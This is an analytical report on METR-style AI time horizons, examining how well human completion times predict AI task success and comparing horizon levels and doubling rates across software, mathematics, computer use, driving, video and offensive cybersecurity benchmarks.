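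Zhao used the repeated attempts to estimate how failure grows with task length after accounting for differences between tasks, and found no model whose failure rate clearly declined during a task. For the five strongest models tested on the original suite, the risk of failure seemed to grow faster than in proportion to human time. Mistakes may compound, or difficulty may rise faster than the time people need. Distinguishing the two would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths. The result also depends on where the human times come from. On TH1.1, Zhao found this faster growth for nine of ten leading models using all the tasks, but for none of them using only the tasks that people had been timed on.

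### Long but easy, short but hard

Many tasks outside software take people longer without adding any steps that matter to a machine. A clerk may need several days to type in 1,000 receipts, but a program that reads one receipt correctly can be run on the rest. Such work splits into independent pieces, which is why METR doesn't count a thousand short problems as one long task. A laboratory technician may wait overnight for a culture to grow, and an electrician may spend an hour traveling to a ten-minute repair. An employer pays for this time, but it doesn't measure how difficult the culture or the repair is. When driving is the task itself, however, a longer trip is harder because each mile is another chance to make a mistake.

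The opposite problem is work that takes people seconds but is hard for machines. The clearest data on it come from computer use. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several applications, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The researchers grouped the tasks by human time and counted a task as hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% of the available points on it.

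| Human completion time | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57% |
| Over 2 hours | 76% |

Human completion time does predict difficulty here, but many tasks that are quick for people are still hard for agents. Agents averaged more than 70% of the points on only one in nine of the tasks that take people under half an hour. One reason is that these agents work from occasional screenshots, so when a pop-up window moves around the screen, they click where the button used to be. A person can close the same window without thinking.

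Agents did need more steps on longer tasks. They needed fewer than 150 steps on 21% of the shortest tasks and on none of the longest. But the number of steps doesn't measure how hard each step is, and a single step could be nearly impossible. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends in software horizons carry over only partially to computer use. Its percentages for short tasks are based on relatively few tasks, since about 70% of the benchmark's tasks take people more than an hour.

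### How β varies between benchmarks

METR could estimate β only where it had scores for individual tasks or for groups of tasks of different lengths.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Source of human times | How well time predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite | Software and research engineering | Mostly timed attempts | β averages about 0.6 and is similar for weak and strong models |
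| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Rule of thumb for easy, medium and hard problems | β is much higher and similar across models |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | Times recorded by two experts | Strongly for GPT-4 Turbo, weakly for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video | β is below METR's cutoff for most models |
| OSWorld (the original version) | Desktop computer use | Length of demonstrations | Not tested |

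The high β on LiveCodeBench isn't good evidence that human time measures difficulty. METR assigned typical times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes to easy, medium and hard problems, based on Kwa's memory of practicing for job interviews. Because the times depend entirely on the difficulty labels, the result mainly confirms that the problems labeled hard are harder. METR calculated that for β to match its own suite, the hard problems would have to take 40 times as long as the easy ones, instead of five times. This implies a β of about 1.4 on LiveCodeBench with the assigned times. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder for reasons other than length, such as needing a cleverer idea.

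On GPQA Diamond, human completion time became less predictive as models improved. It seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's results well, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well on the slow questions as on the quick ones. This matters because the strongest models determine the trend. The pattern is noisy, since the benchmark is small and its questions cover a narrow range of times. Also, once a model can answer nearly everything, many of its remaining errors may come from questions with wrong or ambiguous official answers, and those questions are no more likely to be slow than quick. METR listed this among the explanations it had yet to test.

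In METR's own suite, by contrast, task length seems to matter about equally for all models. In March 2026, METR compared ways of fitting the curve and found that using one β for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than using a separate β for each.

For several benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed a β of 0.6. A wrong β can distort a horizon's growth rate as well as its level. If an AI's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 50% to 80%, its horizon grows fivefold when β is 0.6 but only twofold when β is 1.4. When METR tried the assumed value on LiveCodeBench, the horizon appeared to grow faster than it did with the estimated value. METR had no task-by-task results for its two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, or for the robotics benchmark RLBench, and listed collecting them as its first priority for future work. It therefore mostly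 assumed the link between time and difficulty in the domains least like software.

### Video length and job price

Where nobody has timed people, researchers may turn to something that ought to track human time. Two natural candidates have failed.

The length of a video is only weakly related to how hard it is to answer questions about it. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of the questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Assuming typical lengths of one minute and 42 minutes for the two groups, β is about 0.14. METR estimated that the success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, a horizon that it would make little sense to compare with one for programming. Other video benchmarks gave similar results. On LongVideoBench, models usually scored lower on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to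 60 seconds.

The length of the relevant footage predicted difficulty no better than the length of the whole video. METR tested this because long videos might contain more irrelevant footage. It ran GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video usually needs no more steps than one about a short video. Human times might still predict difficulty where video length doesn't, because a person who can skip through a video may answer in much less time than it takes to play. METR couldn't find any human times to check this.

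The failure of job prices to predict success is more troubling because it occurred within software. SWE-Lancer consists of about 1,400 real freelance programming jobs, for which clients paid more than $1 million in total. A job's price should be a reasonable guide to the hours it takes, yet the success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with price. In January, METR (2026) still could not explain this, and cited it as a reason to think that horizons don't apply to every set of tasks.

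The result has two possible explanations. Price may be a poor guide to hours, since a client may pay extra for urgent work or have a large budget. In that case, the result wouldn't count against hours as a measure of difficulty. Or hours may be a poor guide to difficulty on freelance jobs, which would undermine METR's assumption for paid work. Timing freelancers on a sample of the jobs would help show which explanation is right.

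### The flat stretch in METR's own suite

There is strong evidence that human time tracks difficulty across METR's suite as a whole. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's 170 original tasks using only which models solved them, then compared the estimates with human times. The relationship was roughly linear on a logarithmic scale, and human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty.

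The figure is that high largely because the tasks range from about a second to many hours. Almost any sensible measure would show that choosing a file is easier than writing fast code for a graphics chip. Distinguishing the difficulty of a five-minute task from that of a 20-minute one is much harder, and human time does this poorly.

Both lengths fall within the range of 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty changes little with human time. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AI systems' results and fitted a curve relating it to human time. The curve could vary in steepness but never fall. It improved predictions for held-out tasks on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these systems' new horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

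Nguyen and Fithian propose two checks that would apply equally well in other domains. The first is whether human time predicts success over the relevant range. If two AIs have very different horizons but nearly the same success rates on tasks between those lengths, the difference in horizon is little evidence of a difference in ability. The second is whether multiplying the horizon by a given factor always represents the same amount of progress. It doesn't on METR's tasks, where moving from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one changed success rates less, at every task length, than similar proportional increases elsewhere did.

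Nobody has established why the curve is flat there. The contractors' reading time may partly explain it. If someone spends five minutes of a ten-minute task reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer, the total time reflects the length of the instructions as much as the difficulty of the work. The change in task sets may also matter, since Kwa and colleagues noticed an abrupt drop in success between SWAA's single questions and HCAST's full tasks.

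The flat stretch covers nearly four doublings of human time, which is more than the fivefold difference between a typical easy problem and a typical hard one on LiveCodeBench. A benchmark in another domain could lie entirely within such a stretch, and an assumed β of 0.6 would then turn small gains in score into large growth in its horizon. The same could happen with much longer tasks, for which there is little data in any field. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study of tasks from many occupations in which human time predicted AI success poorly.

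Even where the average relationship between task length and difficulty is a straight line, tasks of the same length can differ enough in difficulty to change the results. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) uses a model that allows each task to be easier or harder than its length suggests. According to Zhao, this changes the estimated 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

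### Measured, estimated and borrowed times

Two people can take very different times to do the same task, so even a measured time is imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but this isn't possible when a task has only one estimate.

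Annotators can estimate completion times much less accurately than METR's researchers, as they did for the easiest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues converted the shortest category, "<15 min fix", into a typical time of 3.9 minutes. When METR had contractors do four of these tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. On two tasks in the one-to-four-hour category, the contractors averaged 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120. The low estimates for easy tasks reduced weak models' time horizons most. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's suite, while o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's suite.

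For its study of other domains, METR had to use times that already existed or could be produced easily. Kwa timed himself on problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and got 24 of 28 right. For the AIME, an American mathematics exam with 15 questions in three hours, he divided the three hours among the questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. An exam's time limit reflects what its organizers think is reasonable, and many contestants run out of time before finishing. METR used demonstrations for RLBench and OSWorld, which may understate the time a task takes because someone who already knows what to do doesn't have to work it out. Self-reports are often the only practical source for office work, as with GDPval, but people don't always remember accurately how long a job took.

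Nathan Witkin, who criticized METR's graph in Transformer, objects that many of these completion times are annotators' guesses and that the benchmarks, like METR's, lack realism. He concludes that similar trends across them don't independently confirm METR's. He is right about the quality of the times. But as with METR's own suite, errors in the times distort the growth rate only if they vary with task length, as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

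Random errors don't cancel out either. The tasks that appear longest in a suite are disproportionately those whose times came out too high, so the best models seem to complete longer tasks than they do. METR estimates that correcting for this could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the plausible range runs from no reduction to 60%. Random error also makes the estimate of β too small, so the same correction might raise 80% horizons by about 20%.

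### Whose time?

How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. In METR's test on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Kwa and colleagues list three issues from that test that each took a maintainer five minutes.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Average score of the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 |
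| B | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.45 |
| C | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0 |

Issue C only required simple comments in ten files, yet none of the three models METR tested could do it reliably. The contractors' times put the issues in the right order, but with only three issues, that could be luck. Also, a task that is a third longer shouldn't take a model from certain success to certain failure.

Maintainers' times understate how hard a task is for an AI that doesn't know the code, because maintainers already know it. Contractors' times overstate the difficulty, since contractors were often slowed by unfamiliar tools and had to look up things the models already knew, such as what "bootstrapping" meant. In METR's sample of recordings, contractors spent more than a quarter of their time on lookups like this, even though the tasks had been designed to need little background.

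This choice could matter even more in other occupations. An accountant who has handled a client's taxes for years might finish a return in an hour that would take a stranger a day. The stranger's time is probably a better guide to whether an AI without access to the client's history will succeed, even when the goal is to predict whether AI can replace the accountant. Completion time also depends on skill. METR based its AIME times on someone who would score about 10 out of 15, roughly the top 250 in the United States, and notes that the best contestants would need less time. It also expects that top engineers would be faster than its contractors.

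Some researchers compare AIs' success rates with people's at each task length, instead of requiring a 50% success rate at every length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* does this with METR's data. Its author concedes that the resulting horizons are very sensitive to the choice of human baselines. The estimated date at which AI reaches human level is less sensitive, and a stronger baseline moves it only from early to late 2026.

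### What failed attempts do to the estimate

People sometimes fail tasks too, and there is no agreed way to count their failures. Suppose two people finish a task in two hours each and a third gives up after four. METR's original method excludes the third person and gives a time of two hours. For some of the benchmarks in its July 2025 study, METR instead used the expected human time per success, which here would be eight hours of work divided by two successes, or four hours. METR also describes a middle option, survival analysis, in which the failed attempt would count as evidence that the task takes that person more than four hours.

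The original method leaves out failed attempts, which makes sense if people fail for reasons that don't apply to AI. METR's contractors sometimes lacked the necessary expertise, and its payment scheme gave them a reason to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the contractors' own 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low. But if people failed because the tasks were hard, leaving out those attempts makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

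METR's time horizons aren't fully comparable across domains because it corrected for human failures in some domains and not in others. On the AIME, it estimated that its reference contestant would get the first question right 98% of the time and the last question 10% of the time. It divided the time for each question by these rates, which barely changes the time for the first question but multiplies the time for the last by ten. If the last question is also the longest, a fivefold range of times becomes a fiftyfold one. An AI that progressed from the easiest question to the hardest would then double its horizon more than five times instead of just over twice. METR didn't correct its software suite this way, and says this may make software horizons look short by comparison.

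Smaller conventions matter less. METR notes that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would make tasks about 25% longer.

### Measures that don't need human time

Where human time doesn't predict difficulty, METR recommends reporting the percentage of tasks that an AI completes. Percentages still show clear progress on Video-MME and GPQA Diamond. But a score of 70% on one benchmark can't be compared with 70% on another, and scores can't rise much further once models approach 100%. Time horizons were meant to fix both problems.

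Item response theory can combine tasks of very different difficulty without timing anyone. Nguyen and Fithian used it to estimate an ability score for each AI from its pattern of successes and failures. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons from their own improved curve did. They suggest that METR's chart may be measuring this general ability and only labeling it in hours. If so, the growth would still be real, but the hours would be less meaningful. The Epoch Capabilities Index already works in a similar way, and its scores have no natural unit.

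Liu and colleagues use METR's tasks to learn how difficulty relates to human time, then infer human times for other benchmarks from AI results alone. This is much cheaper than timing people, and their trend, a doubling about every six months, is close to METR's original one. But the method assumes that the relationship between difficulty and human time holds outside software, which is in doubt. If models fail to close a moving pop-up window, the method will estimate a long human time for that task, even if people can close the window quickly.

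Other measures are closer to economic value. METR suggests tracking how fast an AI completes tasks, or how much faster people work with its help. Both would require records of what the AI costs to run and how long it takes, which a time horizon doesn't include. For driving, the average distance between human interventions already works well. For robots, Nguyen and Fithian think something other than human time may be the best measure of a task's difficulty.

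SWE-Lancer reports earnings, the share of the total payment that an AI would have collected for the jobs it completed. This gives expensive jobs more weight, whether or not they are harder. If 99 jobs pay $100 each and one pays $10,000, an AI that completes all but the expensive one has done 99% of the jobs and earned just under half of the money. Earnings measure economic value most directly, but only for work sold one job at a time, and most employees are paid for their hours.

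## How far do horizons differ between domains?

In the first half of 2025, the best AI models had a 50% time horizon of roughly one to three hours on programming, competition mathematics and science questions, but only a minute or two on tasks that require using a web browser or desktop programs. These estimates come from METR's July 2025 study of other domains, which also found that most of the horizons were growing about as fast as the one for software. Some of the estimates are much more reliable than others, because METR had to use whatever scores and human completion times already existed.

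### From a published score to a horizon

METR ran almost no new experiments. It chose benchmarks that had some information about how long the tasks take people, along with published scores for many leading models.

Where a benchmark reports results for single tasks, or separately for easy, medium and hard ones, METR estimated h and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the model's actual results most probable. Suppose a model solves 80% of ten-minute problems and 50% of 40-minute problems. The horizon is then 40 minutes, because that is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Problem length doubles twice between ten and 40 minutes, and the odds of success fall from 4 to 1, so β is half the natural logarithm of 4, or about 0.69.

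Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, and one number can't determine two unknowns. METR therefore assumed that β was 0.6, the average for its own suite, and searched for the h that reproduces the published score s:

s = average over all tasks of 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

A model might score 70% over repeated attempts at a benchmark with three tasks, which take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes. With a β of 0.6, a horizon of 13 minutes predicts success rates of 90%, 74% and 46%, which average 70%. With a β of 1.2, a horizon of about 10 minutes predicts 98%, 82% and 30%, which also average 70%. The right β can't be determined from the score, but the choice makes little difference here because the two horizons are close. It makes much more difference when scores are very high or very low.

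| Overall score | Horizon if β is 0.6 | Horizon if β is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 50% | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 70% | 13 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 47 minutes |

At 95%, the horizon is either 12 times or three times as long as the longest task, depending on the assumed β. The benchmark has no tasks that long, so the estimate rests mostly on that assumption. The assumption also affects apparent growth. When a model improves from 70% to 95%, its horizon doubles nearly four times under one assumption and just over twice under the other.

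When METR calculated growth rates, it limited this problem by excluding growth far beyond a benchmark's longest tasks. It kept only the models that set a new record, fitted a trend line that could bend, and measured the doubling time over the period in which the line passed from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of the benchmark's task lengths. METR also accounted for lucky guesses, which would give a model 25% on a test with four options per question.

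To check the overall-score method, METR applied it to its own suite. The resulting horizons were within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%. This was an easy test, since the assumed β came from the same suite.

### The 2025 comparison

| Domain | Benchmarks | Source of human times | Horizon and doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research engineering | METR's original suite | Mostly timed attempts | About 100 minutes, doubling about every 4 months since 2024 |
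| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | One programmer's rule of thumb | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Two experts' recorded times | Same range as competitive programming |
| Competition mathematics | MATH, AIME | One researcher's own times (MATH), an exam's time limit (AIME) | Same range, with AIME doubling about every 3 months |
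| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | Demonstrations and recorded traces | 40 to 100 times shorter than the groups above, growing at similar rates |
| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving software | Distance between driver interventions, converted to time | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Robotics | RLBench | Length of demonstrations | No clear slowdown |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME | Length of the video | No meaningful horizon |

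The ranges are wide, and METR warns that any single benchmark's result is fairly noisy. Many of the horizons also lie beyond the task lengths in the benchmark, where the assumed β matters most.

The short horizon for computer use doesn't have this problem. According to Ho, the median OSWorld task took people about 112 seconds, and the best systems in May 2025 scored a little over 40%. A score near 50% puts the horizon close to the typical task length whatever β is, as in the 50% row of the worked example. Errors in the human times are also unlikely to explain the gap. For the horizon to be 40 times longer, the typical task, which someone demonstrated in about two minutes, would have to take a person more than an hour.

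Gaps in published leaderboards are a bigger problem for the growth rates. The earliest LiveCodeBench result is for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, and METR thinks its larger sibling, Claude 3 Opus, would plausibly have done much better. Starting from a weak model makes later growth look too fast. A similar lack of early-2024 models probably made one version of the AIME trend steeper than the version based on Epoch AI's fuller data. Many leaderboards also mix results from models run with different supporting software, so some apparent progress may come from better software rather than better models.

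### Three estimates for hacking

Three other efforts measured horizons in offensive cybersecurity, the work of breaking into computer systems. This domain is close to software, and METR's suite contains cybersecurity tasks. But comparing several estimates for one domain can show how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks and human times.

Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, tested nine models on 552 tasks from five collections. The shortest task, completing a terminal command, took about a second. The longest was a contest problem that took the first team to solve it 25 hours. The best model had a horizon of six minutes, and horizons had doubled about every five months since 2019.

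Peters compared the six minutes with a software horizon of about an hour. With METR's 110-minute horizon for o3, which did slightly worse than the best model on these tasks, the gap is closer to 20-fold. Peters thinks some of the gap reflects the work itself, because an attacker gets little feedback and one wrong step can ruin the attempt. But part of it probably comes from the human times, because elite teams whose members could work in parallel set the contest times, and METR's contractors would have needed much longer.

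Only 40 of the 552 tasks in *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) had times from real contests. Peters, a software engineer, estimated the rest, mostly with help from an AI. Each model had one attempt per task, and the small model o4-mini did better than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably by chance. Peters adds that all the data on longer tasks came from capture-the-flag contests, which cover only a narrow part of real hacking.

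The growth rate since 2019 is also doubtful. Doubling every five months from GPT-2 to mid-2025 means about 13 doublings. If the horizon was six minutes in mid-2025, GPT-2's would have been well under a tenth of a second. That is far shorter than any task in the study, so the early part of the trend is an extrapolation, like the 5% row in the worked example.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organization, published a second estimate in 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes horizons of 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimated doubling time for horizons is 9.8 months measured from 2019 and 5.7 months measured from 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, ten professional security experts took part, and each model could use two million tokens (the word fragments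 in which models read and write).

Lyptus's long-run doubling time is almost twice Peters's, and their horizon estimates differ even more. Extending Peters's trend by ten months, from o4-mini to Opus 4.6, gives a horizon of about 24 minutes, while Lyptus's estimate for Opus 4.6 is eight times as long. Progress in hacking ability may have sped up in those ten months, but differences in tasks, human completion times and limits on the models could explain much of the gap.

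The third estimate comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* mostly reports 80% horizons, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model keeps that figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

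Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the suite can't measure how long its horizon is. Without the token limit, the best models' success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

Timing errors can't explain this jump, because it also appears in a measure that doesn't use human completion times. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines into a single index about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build working attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

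AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one range in six of ten attempts. It also completed a harder range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. On December 1, 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two models had solved AISI's hardest range yet, which has no planted flaw. Ranges are closer to real attacks than the short tasks are, but AISI had only two when it estimated its trend, too few to fit a curve.

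### Horizons without timing people

*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons without measuring how long people take. It covers 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, such as training a program to recognize which of five shapes is hidden among scattered points. Paying people to do the tasks was too expensive, so four language models predicted how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%. The estimated horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months.

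The author had separately predicted human times for three of the tasks, and his times were between a third and an eighth of the models' predictions. Shortening the times for all the tasks to match his lowers the horizons by about the same factors but lengthens the doubling time only to 5.7 months. Neither set of times comes from people doing the work, but the large change in assumed times had little effect on the growth rate, as in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's suite.

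In the WeirdML results, the length of the horizon also depends on how good the work has to be. GPT-5's horizon was shorter for high target scores than for low ones. The author suggests that reaching 50% on one task may take a lot of routine code, while reaching 95% on another may take one brilliant idea. Both might take a person the same time, but the routine code would be much easier for an AI.

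Liu and colleagues use AI results to infer how long tasks take humans. They estimate that the best models had a horizon of about two hours in early 2026, and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes. Both doubled about every six months. Because they take the relationship between difficulty and time from METR's tasks, their estimates can't independently confirm the length of METR's horizons, though their growth rate draws on results from other benchmarks.

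| Estimate | Tasks | Source of human times | Best 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | Hacking | First solutions in contests for 40 tasks, otherwise estimates | 6 minutes | About 5 months since 2019 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | Study with ten security experts | 3.2 hours | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | Timed experts for over a third, otherwise expert estimates | Beyond the suite's range | 4.7 months since late 2024 (80% horizon) |
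| *WeirdML Time Horizons*, 2026 | Unusual machine learning | Predictions by four language models | 37.7 hours | 4.8 months since mid-2023 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Several benchmarks | Inferred from AI results | About 2 hours | About 6 months |

### Which differences in level are real?

Comparing a single model across domains removes the effect of release dates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 3.2 hours on Lyptus's hacking tasks, about 12 hours on METR's suite and 37.7 hours on WeirdML. The longest is about 12 times the shortest, which looks like strong evidence that AI is better at some kinds of technical work than others.

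The evidence that horizons differ between domains is weaker than it looks. With the author's human times, the WeirdML horizon drops to between 5 and 13 hours, about the same as METR's. Cotra's confidence interval for METR's figure, 5.3 to 66 hours, includes the unadjusted WeirdML result, and its lower end is only 2.1 hours above the hacking result. The two hacking estimates differ by a factor of eight after allowing for growth. When estimates from two domains differ by less than about a factor of ten, the difference may well come from the human times, the limits on the models or the particular tasks rather than the domains.

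A gap of 40 to 100 times is much harder to explain that way, so computer use does seem to have been a weaker domain in 2025. METR's study may still miss the extremes. The economist Tamay Besiroglu suggested to METR that chess engines plausibly have horizons of years. Even two board games can differ widely, since computers were superhuman at chess by 1997 but not at Go until 2016. Ho makes a similar point about reading, where AI systems can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR's expectation that horizons across all valuable work span several orders of magnitude is therefore reasonable, but its benchmarks provide only a little direct evidence for it.

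### How similar are the growth rates?

AISI made the best comparison of growth. It calculated that the 80% horizon from late 2024 onward doubled every 4.2 months on METR's tasks and every 4.7 months on its own hacking tasks, though the two groups tested slightly different sets of models. Lyptus's doubling time since 2024 and both WeirdML doubling times are also between four and six months.

This agreement is good evidence that METR's growth rate isn't specific to its own tasks, but much weaker evidence about work in general. This is because hacking and machine learning use many of the same skills as programming, and AI companies train their models heavily on all three.

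METR's 2025 figures cover more kinds of work but agree less well. With doubling times of two and six months, two domains that started level would be 16-fold apart after a year, because the first horizon would grow 64-fold and the second only fourfold. Since the reasoning and software horizons were within a factor of about four of each other in 2025, such large differences in growth are probably either recent or partly noise.

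Over several years, how fast a domain's horizon grows matters far more than how long it is now. A domain with a horizon 100 times shorter than software's is less than seven doublings behind, or a little over two years if both double every four months. METR likewise found computer use about two years behind. But the horizon for driving was doubling only every 20 months. At that rate, it would become eight times longer in five years, compared with about 33,000 times longer for a horizon that doubled every four months. If AI improves as slowly at even a few important kinds of work as it did at driving, the software trend is of very little use for predicting when AI will be able to do them.

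Equal growth rates in horizons may also represent unequal progress in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises little with task length between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's tasks. The computer-use horizon started below this range, while the software horizon had already passed it. If difficulty is similarly flat for computer-use tasks, which nobody has established, the computer-use horizon could seem to catch up quickly without an unusual improvement in ability.

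### The work that is missing

METR acknowledges that its study's sample comes almost entirely from benchmarks, includes few slow domains, and omits much of the best-paid common work.

METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, partly because benchmark tasks are easy to train on. It doesn't know whether horizons on the two differ by a constant factor or grow at different rates. Driving is the only domain in the study with data from real use, and it improved the most slowly. That would be expected if benchmarks exaggerate growth, but driving differs from the other domains in many ways, so this one case isn't enough to tell whether they do.

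METR found no stagnating domains, but its study includes few slow ones, which limits what it can conclude. The study covers about six kinds of work with a usable trend: software, mathematics, science questions, computer use, driving and robotics. If METR had picked these at random from all kinds of work and correctly found that none was stagnating, it could be 95% confident only that at least 61% of all kinds are not stagnating, because 0.61^6 is about 0.05. METR didn't pick them at random, since it needed benchmarks with published scores for many leading models, and those tend to be in fields where AI is already improving.

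Adding domains where AI lags is difficult. METR considered visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI, which are easy for most people, but some puzzle sets exist because AI does badly on them. A short horizon on those puzzles would be weak evidence about paid work. Computer use is the one domain with a clearly short horizon, and METR says it can't tell from its data whether similar domains will catch up or stagnate.

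Management and nursing, which METR calls the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are almost entirely missing from the benchmarks. Management alone has several times software's share of jobs and wages. Managers persuade people and decide what others should do, and nurses examine and treat patients in person. None of the benchmarks tests these skills realistically, and neither do the tasks behind the estimates for hacking and machine learning.

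METR points out that the speed of automation, in AI research or in the wider economy, will probably depend on the last skills that AI acquires. A sample drawn mostly from AI's strongest subjects is therefore an especially poor basis for estimating that speed. In nursing, the horizon that matters might be the one for calming a frightened patient or noticing that someone has become confused since the morning, and no one has tried to measure either.

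## Why are horizons in competition mathematics and question answering so long?

METR estimated that in mid-2025 AI models had far longer horizons in competition mathematics and science questions than in computer use, but not clearly longer ones than in programming. The mathematics horizon did seem to be growing faster than the software horizon. On practice versions of the AIME, a three-hour American exam, it doubled about every three months, compared with about every four months for software. Two years at those rates would multiply the mathematics horizon by 256 and the software horizon by 64.

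### Tests with no room left

Contest scores were already so high that it would soon be impossible to measure that trend. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that xAI's Grok 4 raised the best composite score on high-school competition benchmarks from 85% to 88%. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an experimental OpenAI model then earned 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

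FrontierMath was meant to leave models more room to improve. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark, models solved less than 2% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of Tier 4, the hardest group. By September 2026 the best FrontierMath score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 essay *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

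A score of 94% is consistent with a wide range of horizons. If every problem took people five hours, the horizon would be about 120 hours with a β of 0.6 and about 25 hours with a β of 1.2. Mistakes in the answer key also affect the estimate. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the FrontierMath problems because of errors. If faulty questions accounted for half of the remaining 6% failure rate, excluding them would more than double the horizon at a β of 0.6. METR had already found horizons hard to estimate on GPQA Diamond, where the strongest models did almost as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones.

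The best later measurement comes from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and programming and have single-number answers. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, fitted METR's curve to AI attempts at 50 of these problems. By April 2026 the three strongest models had horizons between 2.6 and 4.3 hours, and the best horizon had doubled about every 75 days over the previous year. Only three or four of the problems take people longer than those horizons, so the estimates are rough. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 3.4 hours, much shorter than its 12 hours on METR's software tasks. On these figures, AI horizons were shorter in mathematics than in software but were growing faster.

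### Which humans?

Much of that reversal may come from the people who set the times. Project Euler records how long after a problem's publication each user submits a correct answer, and Holmes and Schmitt averaged the five fastest times for each problem. Those users, unlike METR's contractors, are among the quickest in the world at this kind of work. Including slower solvers lengthens every model's horizon:

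| Solvers used for the human time | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest one | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Fastest five | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
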